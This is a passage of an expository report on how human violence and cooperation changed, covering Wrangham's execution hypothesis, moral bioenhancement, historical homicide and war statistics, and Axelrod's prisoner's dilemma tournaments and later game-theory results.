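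Humans seem to be this kind of animal. Wrangham estimates that physical fights within human groups are between a hundred and a thousand times less frequent than among wild chimpanzees or bonobos. Strangers can share a crowded railway carriage without fighting. Yet people also organise ambushes, executions and wars. In most primates that live in groups of several males and females, the best fighters have the most children. To explain the low level of reactive aggression in humans, Wrangham asked what could have stopped this pattern.

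His answer is that weaker males joined together to execute the bullies. He assumes that before our species emerged, the strongest male in each group ruled by beating the others one at a time. Weaker males could not safely challenge him alone, and acting together was also dangerous unless each could trust the rest to turn up. Once language was good enough, they could share their grievances, test each other's loyalty and plan a killing that put them at little risk. Men who bullied others were killed and their genes became rarer, while men with quicker tempers than their neighbours had reason to control themselves.

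Anthropologists have observed parts of this system in living societies. Mobile hunter-gatherers often have no dominant male, because a coalition keeps anyone from taking control. Its members usually start with milder measures, and the men resort to killing when these fail.

The breeder's equation gives a rough estimate of how much killing the hypothesis requires. Suppose a group kills the most aggressive 1% of its men in every generation, before they have children, and that aggression has the heritability of 0.35 used for the foxes. The average aggression of the surviving men is then about 0.027 standard deviations lower. Mothers contribute half the genes and are not selected, so S is half of that, and R is a little under 0.005. At this rate, average aggression would take about 210 generations, or some 5,300 years, to fall by one standard deviation. Wrangham describes a process lasting 300,000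 years, so the executions could have been rare. However, a very aggressive man who fathered ten children before he was killed would have offset much of their effect.

On this account, our species became calmer because people planned and carried out the killing of hot-tempered men. The executioners needed patience, secrecy and allies, so this selection may have spared or even favoured men who were good at conspiracy. Wrangham leaves open how the decline of reactive aggression affected proactive aggression. But the hypothesis gives no reason to expect that people became more reluctant to kill when they could do it safely, as the invaders on Rēkohu could in 1835.

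It doesn't give much reason to expect kindness either. The conspirators gained by getting rid of someone who took their food and mates. A child or captive who could not join the coalition might also be safer after the tyrant's death, but only if the new rulers cared about them or had some use for them. Ability did help some of the weak here, since language let those who could band together defeat a stronger man.

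### The evidence from bones and genes

Wrangham dates the change using the domestication syndrome. Archaeologists recognise domesticated animals by their shorter faces, smaller teeth, smaller bodies, smaller brains and less difference between the sexes. The oldest known fossils of the *Homo sapiens* lineage, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 315,000 years old and have shorter faces, smaller teeth and less prominent brows than their ancestors. Wrangham also cites studies of living men in which those with narrower faces tended to be less reactively aggressive.

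Brain size fits less neatly. According to Shilton and colleagues, human brains grew throughout most of the evolution of *Homo* and shrank, by about a tenth, only in the last 10,000 years, long after self-domestication is supposed to have begun. And if Lord and colleagues are right that tameness may not cause the other traits even in foxes, a short face is weak evidence of a mild temper. Softer food or chance might also change a face.

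Genetic evidence has the advantage of not depending on skulls. Shilton and colleagues cite a comparison that found 15 genes on which selection appears to have acted in both modern humans and dogs, but only four of them had characteristics linked to the domestication syndrome. In 2019 Matteo Zanella and colleagues studied neural crest cells from people with Williams syndrome, a condition in which a piece of chromosome 7 is missing and people are often unusually friendly to strangers. They found that one of the missing genes, BAZ1B, influences many others involved in forming the face, including an unusually large number that differ between modern humans and Neanderthals. This links genes to faces more firmly than to aggression. It also does not show who or what did the selecting, so it is compatible with both executions and gentler causes.

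### Rival explanations

Shilton and colleagues think that selection favoured emotional control, beginning with *Homo erectus*, well over a million years before the Moroccan fossils. People learned to hold back, adjust or summon their anger as the situation and local customs required, first through music and mime and later through language. A domesticated fox is calm with nearly everyone, whereas a person can be calm at a wedding and violent in a battle the next day, which looks more like control than tameness. Shilton and colleagues also quote Darwin, who objected to calling humans domesticated because nobody had controlled their breeding.

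Wrangham accepts that species with bigger brains have more self-control, but he doesn't think this explains why humans became less aggressive. A strong male who got more mates by attacking rivals had no reason to control himself unless somebody punished him for it. Both explanations may be right, since the threat of execution would favor people who could keep their tempers. But they have different implications for kindness. If our ancestors lost the impulse to attack, it should stay weak even when violence would be useful, but if they gained control over it, they could still act on it when it suited them.

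He makes the same objection to the theory that women chose gentler men as mates. Women's choice of mates matters in human societies now, but female choice would have mattered less in a species where large males could force females to mate, as aggressive male chimpanzees often do.

Other explanations rely on group selection, in which a trait that disadvantages its bearer can spread because groups with many such individuals survive and grow while others decline. In one version, parochial altruism, generosity within a group evolves together with hostility to outsiders. In 2007 Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated small groups that sometimes traded and sometimes fought. Their agents could be altruistic or selfish towards their own group, and tolerant or hostile towards others. Neither altruism nor hostility was likely to evolve on its own, since altruists made sacrifices for benefits that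 everyone in the group shared, and hostile agents lost the gains from trade. But the two traits could spread together through wars that altruistic fighters won. The simulated populations tended to settle either with many hostile altruists and frequent war, or with many tolerant, selfish agents and peace. Tolerant altruists, the agents closest to being kind to everyone, did badly in both conditions.

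Wrangham doubts that competition between groups made humans docile. Chimpanzees kill members of neighbouring groups at rates similar to those of mobile hunter-gatherers, and their groups are at least as genetically distinct, yet selection has not made chimpanzees docile. Human groups also seldom died out completely and took in many newcomers, which would have reduced the genetic differences between them. Success in war doesn't seem to require peace within a society either, since societies that fight more wars also have more violence between individuals. Wrangham is more open to a role for competition between customs, which he thinks may have sped up a process that began with executions.

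He also admits that his proposal's main weakness is that nobody knows when language became good enough for a conspiracy, and the killings left no record that anyone could check. He prefers the execution hypothesis largely because it explains what happened to the violent males, and because language, unlike weapons, might have been unique to our species. This is an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on how complete the list of alternatives is. The hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence that people are less reactively aggressive than other apes is much stronger than the evidence about how they became so.

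### Making people kinder on purpose

If selection changed human temperament by accident, people might be able to change it deliberately and without killing anyone. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have defended moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs, genetic techniques or other biological means to improve people's moral dispositions. They argued for it in a 2008 paper and developed the argument in their 2012 book, *Unfit for the Future*.

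Persson and Savulescu argued that human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care most about those close to them and about the near future, and their sympathy hardly grows as the number of victims rises. Technology has given small groups, and may soon give individuals, the means to kill millions. It is easier to do great harm than great good, so even a tiny minority of malicious people is dangerous. Greater intelligence alone would make this worse, because it would put dangerous knowledge into more hands sooner. They concluded that moral education was too slow by itself and that scientists should look for biological means to support it. They did not claim that any effective treatment existed yet.

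One objection is that people who refuse the treatment can exploit those who accept it. If most of a population took a drug that made them cooperate with everybody, the refusers would prosper, as defectors do among cooperators in the one-round prisoner's dilemma. The refusers would also tend to be the people who most needed the drug, since ruthless people have little wish to become less ruthless.

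Persson and Savulescu foresaw that some people would refuse treatment, and argued in 2008 that a safe treatment should be compulsory, as schooling is. Parker Crutchfield later argued that a compulsory programme should also be secret, because secrecy would interfere less with people's lives. But compulsion would work only where someone could enforce it. If one country treated its whole population, a neighbour that declined would be in the position of Schmookler's ambitious tribe. The officials in charge would also have to be trustworthy before they were treated themselves, and if the programme were secret, nobody outside it could check them.

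Another reply is that the treatment shouldn't produce people who cooperate with everybody. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen the sense of justice as well as altruism, and they trace it to the feelings that lead people to repay like with like, such as gratitude for help and anger at cheats. Someone with both would be closer to Maynard Smith and Price's Retaliator than to their Mouse. This answers the objection in principle, but it would be hard to find a drug that does both. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that boosts the effect of serotonin in the brain. The volunteers became less willing to approve of harming one person to save several, but they also became less likely to reject unfair offers of money, which was their only way of punishing the person who made them. Trut's tame foxes had raised serotonin too. In the same year Carsten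 De Dreu and colleagues reported that oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, made men more generous to their own group and more defensive towards a threatening rival group. This looks like parochial altruism, though other researchers have since questioned many results from oxytocin sprays.

Defenders can also say that treated people need not face the refusers alone. A gentler majority might be more willing to pay for courts and police, which could make exploitation unprofitable. But the protection would then come from the law, which can restrain violent people whether or not anyone has been treated.

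## The fall in homicide and the dispute over war

European courts have been recording and punishing killings since the Middle Ages. In 1278 royal judges in London reviewed every homicide in the 25 years since their last visit. Their clerks listed 145, or about six a year. The city had perhaps 40,000 inhabitants, so the rate was around 15 killings per 100,000 people a year. Most of the killings resulted from quarrels that escalated, including two that began after games of chess.

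The criminologist Manuel Eisner (2003), in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, collected about 390 local estimates like this one from more than ninety publications and combined them with national statistics from ten countries. The early figures come mostly from coroners' inquests, trial records and lists of people whom towns had banished for homicide. The table gives his average rates per 100,000 people a year. Where a century has two figures, they are for its beginning and end.

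| Century | All estimates | England | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th | 32 | 23 | 56* |
| 15th | 41 | no data | 73* |
| 16th | 19 | 7 | 47 |
| 17th | 11 | 6, 4 | 32* |
| 18th | 3.2 | 2, 1 | 12*, 9 |
| 19th | 2.6 | 2, 1.3 | 18, 5.5 |
| 20th | 1.4 | 0.8, 1.2 | 3.9, 1.7 |

*Fewer than five estimates.

Homicide rates fell at different times in different places. England's had already fallen far by 1600, while Sweden's fell mostly between about 1620 and 1750. Italy's was still 18 per 100,000 people in the early nineteenth century, then fell by nine-tenths in about 150 years. A change in inherited temperament could hardly explain such a rapid fall.

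Homicide rates in Western Europe reached a low of about 0.5 around 1950, then rose until the early 1990s. In *Modernity Strikes Back?*, Eisner traces both the long fall and the later rise mainly to violence between men in public places. The rate is now around 1, according to an Our World in Data summary that Human Progress quotes in *Homicide rates have declined dramatically over the centuries*.

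### How far to trust the figures

Estimates of the homicide rate for the same century often differ by a factor of ten, because populations are uncertain and the results depend heavily on the kind of record used. The apparent plunge in German rates in the early fifteenth century probably arises because historians have lists of banished suspects for the years before it and only court proceedings for the years after. *Hard numbers*, a critique of such series, points out that they rest on the assumption that authorities punished and recorded killings fairly consistently.

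Some of these errors would make the real fall steeper than the table suggests. In late medieval and early modern Amsterdam, perhaps as few as one killing in ten led to a trial, so rates based on early court records may be much too low. Better medicine, however, makes the fall in violence look steeper than it was, because a stabbing that would once have been a homicide may now be an assault. In mid-nineteenth-century New York, about half of homicide victims survived for more than a day, and modern doctors could probably have saved most of them. But even if we halve the medieval rates, they are still more than ten times today's, and most of the fall came before medicine could do much for the wounded.

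In 1981 the political scientist Ted Gurr drew a similar curve for England from about thirty estimates, and Eisner found that adding hundreds more from across Europe hardly changed it. The size of the fall is uncertain, but bad records seem unlikely to explain all of it.

### Punishment, trade, manners and sympathy

Historians usually begin explaining the fall in homicide with Norbert Elias, a German sociologist who wrote in the 1930s. He argued that rulers took the right to use force away from the nobility, while trade made people depend on more strangers. Both changes rewarded people who could keep their tempers and plan ahead. Eisner takes the theory seriously but warns that scholars devised most such explanations after they had seen the figures.

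Medieval courts were often lenient with a man who killed in anger or to defend his honour. In fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher named Welti Oechen fatally stabbed another butcher who had called his family villains. The judges ruled it an honourable manslaughter, so Oechen paid the victim's family and went on to live a respectable life. During the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, rulers across Europe made it their policy to take such cases out of the hands of families and punish the killers as criminals.

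But the places with the most policing weren't always the safest. Some Italian cities had a policeman for every 145 inhabitants and remained violent, while killing declined in the Low Countries without a strong central government. The historian Randolph Roth found that a sudden fall in homicide in colonial New England coincided with growing solidarity among the colonists, not with stronger courts or better policing. The colonists had drawn together in wars against Native Americans and the French, so this peace looks much like parochial altruism. Eisner concludes that the fall in homicide corresponds better with trust and a government people accept as legitimate than with coercion.

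If trade reduced violence, it did so as a by-product. Merchants wanted profits, and killing customers or suppliers would have reduced those profits. By the late nineteenth century, homicide was rarest in the most industrial and urban parts of Europe, which fits this explanation. These areas also had more schools and higher literacy, so we can't tell from this pattern how much of the difference was due to trade.

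The change in manners was also largely a by-product. In fourteenth-century Venice, nobles made up about 4% of the population but committed 22% of recorded assaults. Elias thought that as warriors became courtiers, they had to restrain themselves to advance, and that other classes then copied them. Gradually, men were no longer expected to answer an insult with a knife. Some of the change was deliberate, though, since churches and magistrates tried to discipline people through schooling and rules about drinking, feasts and church attendance.

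Wider sympathy comes closest to kindness as this report uses the word. Killings fell in Swedish towns after about 1630, though state intervention did not grow to match. During the same period, the Lutheran church paid more attention to sin, human dignity and empathy for the weak. The preaching was deliberate, but it is hard to know how much it changed what people felt.

The sex of the victims offers some indirect evidence about whether sympathy for the weak was the main cause of the fall. Between the thirteenth and sixteenth centuries, the overall homicide rate was about 30 per 100,000 people, and women were about 7% of victims. In the eighteenth century the rate was about 3, and women were 27% of victims. The killing of men fell by roughly 92%, and that of women by only about 60%. If sympathy had been the main cause, we might expect women to have benefited at least as much as men. Medieval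 records may have missed more killings inside the home, which would hide part of the fall for women. Still, the biggest change was in fights between men who could hurt each other.

### How a fine changes the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose a court fines anyone who defects against a cooperator. Exploiting a cooperator earned 5 points and now earns 5 minus the fine, while mutual cooperation still earns 3. So any fine above 2 removes the temptation. These are the payoffs with a fine of 3:

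| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Defect | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Nobody's motives have changed. The players still care only about their own points, but someone who expects cooperation now does better by cooperating.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium because this court doesn't fine people who defect against each other. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 1 + p, so cooperating is better only when p is above one-half. A fine of 6 would lower that threshold to one-fifth. People who distrust each other may therefore keep defecting even under a court that works, which may partly explain why trust seems to have mattered in the homicide record. If the court fined every defection more than 2 points, cooperating would be better whatever the other player did.

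For a fine to deter offenders, they also have to expect the court to catch them. If it catches only one in ten, as may have happened in Amsterdam, the average penalty is a tenth of the official fine, so the official fine would have to exceed 20 points.

The fine protects kind people as well as restraining selfish ones. In the earlier population of 90% cooperators, their share falls to 84% after one generation without the fine. With a fine of 3, it rises to 93%, because defectors earn 1.9 on average and cooperators earn 2.7. But a court helps people who cannot retaliate only if it recognizes that they can be wronged. Moriori, for example, stayed enslaved for about twenty years under British rule.

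### Pinker and the long peace

War is a harder case because states have no court above them that can punish them in the same way. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that many kinds of violence had declined, including tribal raiding, murder, slavery and the beating of children. He also described a "long peace" since 1945, in which great powers and developed states had almost stopped fighting each other. He did not think human nature had become much better. According to a review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), he mainly credited changes in people's circumstances, including the growth of commerce and the state.

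His critics replied that a few quiet decades may not show that war has declined, because the sizes of wars have a heavy tail. Very large wars are rare, but much more common than they would be if sizes followed a bell curve, as human heights roughly do. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Aaron Clauset (2019) imagines that Americans' heights keep their current average but vary as the sizes of wars do. About 180 million people would be 17 cm tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Even a large sample of these people could miss the few tallest and badly underestimate the average height.

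For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, Clauset's best estimate is that a war ten times as large is only about 3.4 times as rare. Out of 100 wars that each killed at least 10,000 soldiers, we should expect about 30 to have killed at least 100,000, nine at least a million, and two or three at least ten million. Those two or three would account for most of the deaths. A period that happens to have none of them will look peaceful even if the risk of such wars hasn't changed.

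Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years. Conflicts that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average. If such wars occur at random at a constant rate, the chance of sixty years without one is about 52%. Pinker preferred to adjust for population, because a person's risk of dying in a war depends on the size of the population. This adjustment gives old wars more weight and shortens the average gap to 35 years, but the chance of sixty years without such a war is still about 18%. Cirillo and Taleb concluded that the data gave no evidence for or against a real change. They also said that humanity had been "as violent as usual" for 500 years, which doesn't follow from failing to find a trend.

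Clauset's *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) tested the long peace more directly, using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. It counted the deadliest quarter as large wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Large wars began about every 6.2 years before 1940 and every 12.8 years afterwards. Clauset then simulated many alternative histories, keeping the date of each war but drawing its size at random from the whole list. About 62% of them contained a stretch at least as long and quiet as the one after 1940, so luck could easily have produced the postwar quiet.

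Clauset also estimated that, at the postwar rate of large wars, the peace would have to last about another 100 years before luck became an unlikely explanation. It would take only a few decades less if there were no large wars at all. Because there are so few large wars to count, the test could easily miss a moderate improvement. He accepts this, and says only that a dramatic change is unlikely.

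The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar view from the past five centuries. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, he counted an average of two systemic wars (wars on the scale of the two world wars) per century, which gives a 2% chance of one in any year. At that rate, the chance of going 70 years without one is about 24%. The chance falls below 5%, the usual threshold for ruling out luck, after about 150 years.

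In *Only the Dead* (2019), Braumoeller argued that more peaceful periods depended on international orders, such as the agreement among Europe's great powers after Napoleon's defeat, rather than on the spread of humane values. He also thought these orders made conflict with outsiders more likely, according to a review in Law & Liberty. The Iroquois Confederacy fits this pattern.

### Pinker's answer and the latest figures

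Pinker answered Taleb in 2012, before these tests appeared. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, he wrote that the long peace was a fact about the past, not a forecast, and that his book had discussed heavy tails at length. He doubted that luck explained the peace, because states had also shortened military service, cut military spending relative to their economies and nearly given up conquering territory. Developed countries had stopped planning wars against one another. He added that war could become less likely while the worst possible war became more destructive. He later objected, in National Geographic's *Study challenges theory modern nations are less warlike*, that Braumoeller had counted minor clashes alongside major wars.

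This is a fair reply to tests that use only dates and death tolls, since they cannot detect a change in who fights whom. France and Germany may have become much less likely to fight each other. Clauset allows that peace in Europe could be genuine and that more frequent wars elsewhere could have hidden it in the worldwide figures. But small armies and friendly diplomacy can be results of peace as well as causes of it, and governments can reverse them. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine attempted the kind of conquest that Pinker thought had almost disappeared.

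The most recent figures are worse. *UCDP* (2026), the annual report of Uppsala University's conflict data programme, counts 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records begin in 1946. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023, and thirteen killed at least 1,000 people in battle. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people, up from 187,000 in 2024 according to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026). The Russia-Ukraine war killed at least 94,700 of them. Another 76,500 died in attacks on civilians, more than five times as many as in 2024, largely because of massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher.

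These numbers don't refute Pinker, because a few terrible years can't establish a trend any more than a few quiet decades can. They do show that war between states has not faded away as duelling did.

Some strong governments have also failed to keep their people safe. Cirillo and Taleb's list of conflicts includes the killings under Stalin and Mao, who faced no rival power at home that could stop them. With that large exception, the contrast between homicide and war supports the limited conclusion that violence has fallen most clearly where a common power enforces peace, especially one that people accept. Sudan has lost such a power, and Russia and Ukraine have not shared one since they became separate states.

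## Axelrod's tournaments and the results that qualified them

States have no court above them, but they can punish one another because they will meet again. So can neighbours and trading partners. Game theorists model such relationships with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players play many rounds and can respond to each other's earlier moves. Direct reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who have cooperated with you, needs no judge because the players do the punishing themselves.

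By the late 1970s psychologists had run hundreds of experiments with this game, but nobody knew how best to play it. The political scientist Robert Axelrod tried to find out by holding a computer tournament, which he described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980).

### The two tournaments

Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs and received 14. Each program played 200 rounds against every other, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two programs that always cooperated would earn 600 points each, and two that never did would earn 200 each. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, won with an average of 504 points and was also the simplest program. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

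The top eight programs were the only "nice" ones, Axelrod's term for programs that are never the first to defect, at least until the last few moves. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. The nice programs did well mainly because they earned about 600 points whenever they played each other.

Greedier programs tended to lower their own scores. One called Joss played tit for tat, except that one time in ten it answered cooperation with defection. When it first did this against tit for tat, in round six, the two began taking turns defecting. After Joss did it again in round 25, both defected for the rest of the game. Joss won by 241 points to 236, but each would have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

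Axelrod also found that a more forgiving program, tit for two tats, would have come first. It retaliates only after two defections in a row. He had sent it to the contestants as a sample entry, but nobody submitted it.

Axelrod received 62 entries from six countries for his second tournament, described in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). The contestants had all seen the results of the first. This time they did not know how long each game would last, because Axelrod wanted to remove the reason to defect that a known last round creates. If both players know that round 200 is the last, they should both defect in it, since nobody can punish them afterwards. That removes any reason to cooperate in round 199, and so on back to the start.

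Rapoport entered tit for tat again and won again. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered tit for two tats, which came only 24th. Some contestants had guessed that others would be forgiving and had written programs to exploit them. One of these, Tester, defected in the first round to see whether the other player would retaliate. If it did, Tester began to cooperate, and if not, Tester went on to defect in alternate rounds. Tester took many points from tit for two tats but finished 46th, because it did badly against programs that retaliated. The payoffs were the same in both tournaments, but the best amount of forgiveness changed because the opponents did.

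Tit for tat's original win involved some luck. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving programs to run on modern computers and repeated the contest 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the repeats. A program by Otto Borufsen that had come third in 1980 won most of the others. It plays much like tit for tat but has ways to end cycles of retaliation, and it stops cooperating with opponents that seem hostile or random.

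Axelrod then ran an ecological simulation, applying the replicator dynamics to the tournament scores to see what would happen if successful programs became more common. By the fiftieth generation the bottom third of the programs had almost vanished. A program called Harrington, the only one in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs. As those died out it had fewer to exploit, and by the thousandth generation it was gone too. Tit for tat was then the most common program and still growing.

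This result is encouraging for cooperation, but the simulation introduced no new programs. It could show which of the 63 would outlast the others, but not whether the survivors could withstand a program that nobody had submitted.

### Winning without beating anyone

Tit for tat can't score more than its opponent in any game. It defects only after the other player has defected, so the other player is always the first to take 5 points while tit for tat gets 0. After that, tit for tat can at best draw level, so it either ties or loses by exactly 5 points, as it did against Joss.

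Tit-for-tat can still win a tournament, because the ranking depends on total points. Suppose two tit-for-tat players and one unconditional defector each play 200 rounds against the other two. The defector beats both opponents by 204 to 199 and finishes with 408 points. The tit-for-tat players each score 600 against each other and finish with 799. The defector would win if the ranking depended on games won. Reciprocity therefore does well when rewards depend on a player's own total, but much less well when they depend on outscoring the opponent.

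### How much future cooperation needs

Let δ be the probability that another round will follow the present one. A player who always cooperates with tit for tat earns 3 in every round, which gives an expected total of 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). A player who always defects earns 5 once and then 1 in each later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Permanent defection fails to do better when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

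A subtler opponent might defect, cooperate once to make peace, and then defect again. It would earn 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − δ²). This fails to do better when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5/(1 − δ²), which simplifies to δ ≥ 2/3.

The second condition is stricter, so cooperation with tit for tat is safe only if δ is at least two-thirds, meaning that games last at least three rounds on average. We don't need to check more complicated plans, because tit for tat's next move depends only on its opponent's last one. The opponent is therefore always in one of two situations, with tit for tat about to cooperate or about to defect. Making the same choice each time a situation recurs leads to steady cooperation, steady defection or alternation, and no other plan can earn more than the best of these.

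The calculation assumes that each player can hurt the other equally. If one becomes so strong that the other's retaliation would barely hurt it, a long future no longer gives it a reason to cooperate.

Tit for tat is only one way to sustain cooperation. In this game, each player can guarantee an average of 1 point a round by always defecting. The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, shows that any pair of average scores the players could produce together can result from a Nash equilibrium, provided both scores are above 1 and δ is high enough. The players follow an agreed pattern, and if either departs from it, the other defects forever.

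These patterns need not be fair, and a long future can also support exploitation. Suppose one player always cooperates, while the other cooperates and defects in alternate rounds. The first averages 1.5 points per round and the second 4. If δ is at least 0.85 and any departure leads to permanent defection, neither can gain by breaking the arrangement. The first player accepts it because permanent defection would bring only 1 point per round.

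It can also support mutual defection, because the best reply to someone who always defects is always to defect, however long the game lasts. The table gives the row player's expected totals when δ is 0.9, so that games last ten rounds on average.

| | Against tit for tat | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 30 | 30 | 0 |
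| Unconditional defector | 14 | 50 | 10 |

A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors earns 9 points per game to their 10, so it will not spread. But it loses so little in each of these games that it can spread with a small amount of assortment, the tendency of like to meet like. If more than one in 21 of its games is with another tit-for-tat player, it earns more than 10 on average and starts to multiply.

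### Unconditional cooperators let defectors in

The table also shows a weakness in tit for tat. When everyone cooperates, tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators behave identically, and both earn 30. Unconditional cooperators can therefore become more common by chance, as Mice can among Maynard Smith and Price's Retaliators. Biologists call this neutral drift, because selection neither favors nor opposes it.

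Drift becomes dangerous when a defector arrives. In a population where a fraction a are unconditional cooperators and the rest play tit for tat, a rare defector earns 50a + 14(1 − a) on average. Once a exceeds four-ninths, or about 44%, this is more than 30 and defectors spread. Unconditional cooperators suffer most, so tit for tat may recover if enough of its players are left. The population was safe only while enough players were ready to retaliate, but being ready gave them no advantage when everyone cooperated. Selection in this model acts on what players do, and a model where it acted on their motives might give a different result.

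Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that the problem affects every pure strategy, meaning one that never chooses at random, when the future matters enough. Two copies of a pure strategy always produce the same sequence of moves when they meet, so most of their instructions for responding to other behaviour are never used. A mutant that differs only in those unused instructions does just as well as the original. If a third strategy then appears and the mutant scores higher against it than the original does, the mutant becomes more common.

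For example, tit for two tats can drift into a population of tit-for-tat players. Suppose mutation occasionally produces "suspicious" players, who defect in the first round and copy their opponent afterwards. Tit for tat and a suspicious player take turns defecting for the rest of the game, which earns tit for tat 23.7 when δ is 0.9. Tit for two tats overlooks the first defection and earns 27, so it spreads. But the suspicious players earn 32 against tit for two tats, more than the 30 that cooperators earn together, so they then spread too.

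Boyd and Lorberbaum concluded that several of Axelrod's claims about the evolution of reciprocity were in doubt. Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton had argued that tit for tat was stable, but they meant only that no rare invader could earn more than tit for tat, though one could earn the same. So both results are correct, and the disagreement is about how strict the standard for stability should be.

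Drift can also bring cooperation back to a population of defectors. A suspicious player would return cooperation, but among defectors it never meets any, so it scores the same as they do and can become common by chance. If a tit-for-tat player then appears, it earns 23.7 against suspicious players, who earn only 10 with each other, so tit for tat can spread.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

The results so far assume that players never make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns exploiting each other until another mistake occurs. That second mistake is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to mutual cooperation. Over a long game, the pair spend a quarter of their time in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half taking turns exploiting each other. Each averages 2.25 points per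 round instead of 3, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins. Rarer mistakes don't raise this average, because each run of retaliation then lasts longer.

In the early 1990s Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund studied two strategies that repair such errors. One of them, generous tit for tat, always answers cooperation with cooperation but forgives a defection with some probability g. If it forgives too often, opponents can exploit it. An opponent who defects once gains 2 points immediately, and if it cooperates in the next round it can expect to lose 3(1 − g) to retaliation. In a long game, that expected loss deters defection only if g is below one-third. When two players forgive at about that rate, a feud ends after two further retaliations on average. The limit on g depends only on the payoffs, so a player who cared nothing for others would have reason to forgive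 just as often.

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that earned 3 or 5 points and switches if it earned 0 or 1. When one of two such players defects by mistake, it earns 5 and defects again, while the other earns 0 and switches to defection. Both earn 1 in that next round, so both return to cooperation in the round after.

This strategy also solves the problem of drift, but it does so by exploiting players who never retaliate, which is the opposite of kindness as defined here. If it defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 5 and keeps defecting. Unconditional cooperators then do worse than everyone else and cannot become common.

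Win-stay, lose-shift is also vulnerable, because it cooperates every second round with an unconditional defector. The defector earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, which averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation. With these payoffs, the strategy is on the edge of being open to invasion by defectors. It resists them only if mutual cooperation earns slightly more than 3.

Mistakes can also make a strategy more stable. They bring a player's unused instructions into use, so mutants that differ in those instructions no longer do equally well. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if mistakes are always possible, but it must be the best reply to itself after every possible history of play. Unconditional defection meets this condition, so mistakes can stabilize bad outcomes as well as good ones.

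When Knight and colleagues gave every move in Axelrod's second tournament a 1% chance of going wrong, cooperation fell from 75% to 65% of moves. Borufsen's program, which had ways of ending feuds, finished tenth, ahead of tit for tat. The winner cooperated slightly less than average. Knight and colleagues point out that the comparison is a little unfair to the contestants of 1980, since many would have made their programs more forgiving if they had known about the errors.

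### Extortion and generosity

In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that a player who remembers only the last round can choose a linear relation between the two players' long-run average scores and enforce it whatever the opponent does. They called the strategies that do this zero-determinant strategies, after a step in their proof.

Let X be the average score of the player using such a strategy and Y the opponent's. Extortionate strategies enforce X − 1 = χ(Y − 1), where χ is greater than 1. Mutual defection gives each player 1 point, so an extortioner's gain above that level is χ times its opponent's. The biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin identified generous strategies, which enforce 3 − X = χ(3 − Y). Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, so a generous player's loss relative to that level is χ times its opponent's.

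*Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) gives an example of extortion with χ = 3. The table shows how the extortioner chooses its next move.

| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change in its chance of cooperating | (X − 1) − 3(Y − 1) for that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
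| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column shows the expected change in the extortioner's cooperation from its last move to its next. If it has just cooperated and will do so again with probability 11/13, the change is −2/13, or −4/26. Over a long game, its switches away from cooperation must balance its switches back, so these changes average zero. The last column is 26 times the third, so it also averages zero. That gives X − 1 = 3(Y − 1), whatever the opponent does.

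Against an unconditional cooperator, this extortioner cooperates in seven rounds out of eleven. It averages about 3.73 points per round, and its victim about 1.91. The victim cannot do better by fighting back, because the two scores rise and fall together. Its best reply is to cooperate fully, as *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) notes, and this earns the extortioner more points than mutual cooperation would. Remembering more of the past doesn't help the victim either. But a victim who understands what is happening can refuse to cooperate, which holds both players to 1 point per round until the extortioner offers better terms. Press and Dyson compared this to an ultimatum.

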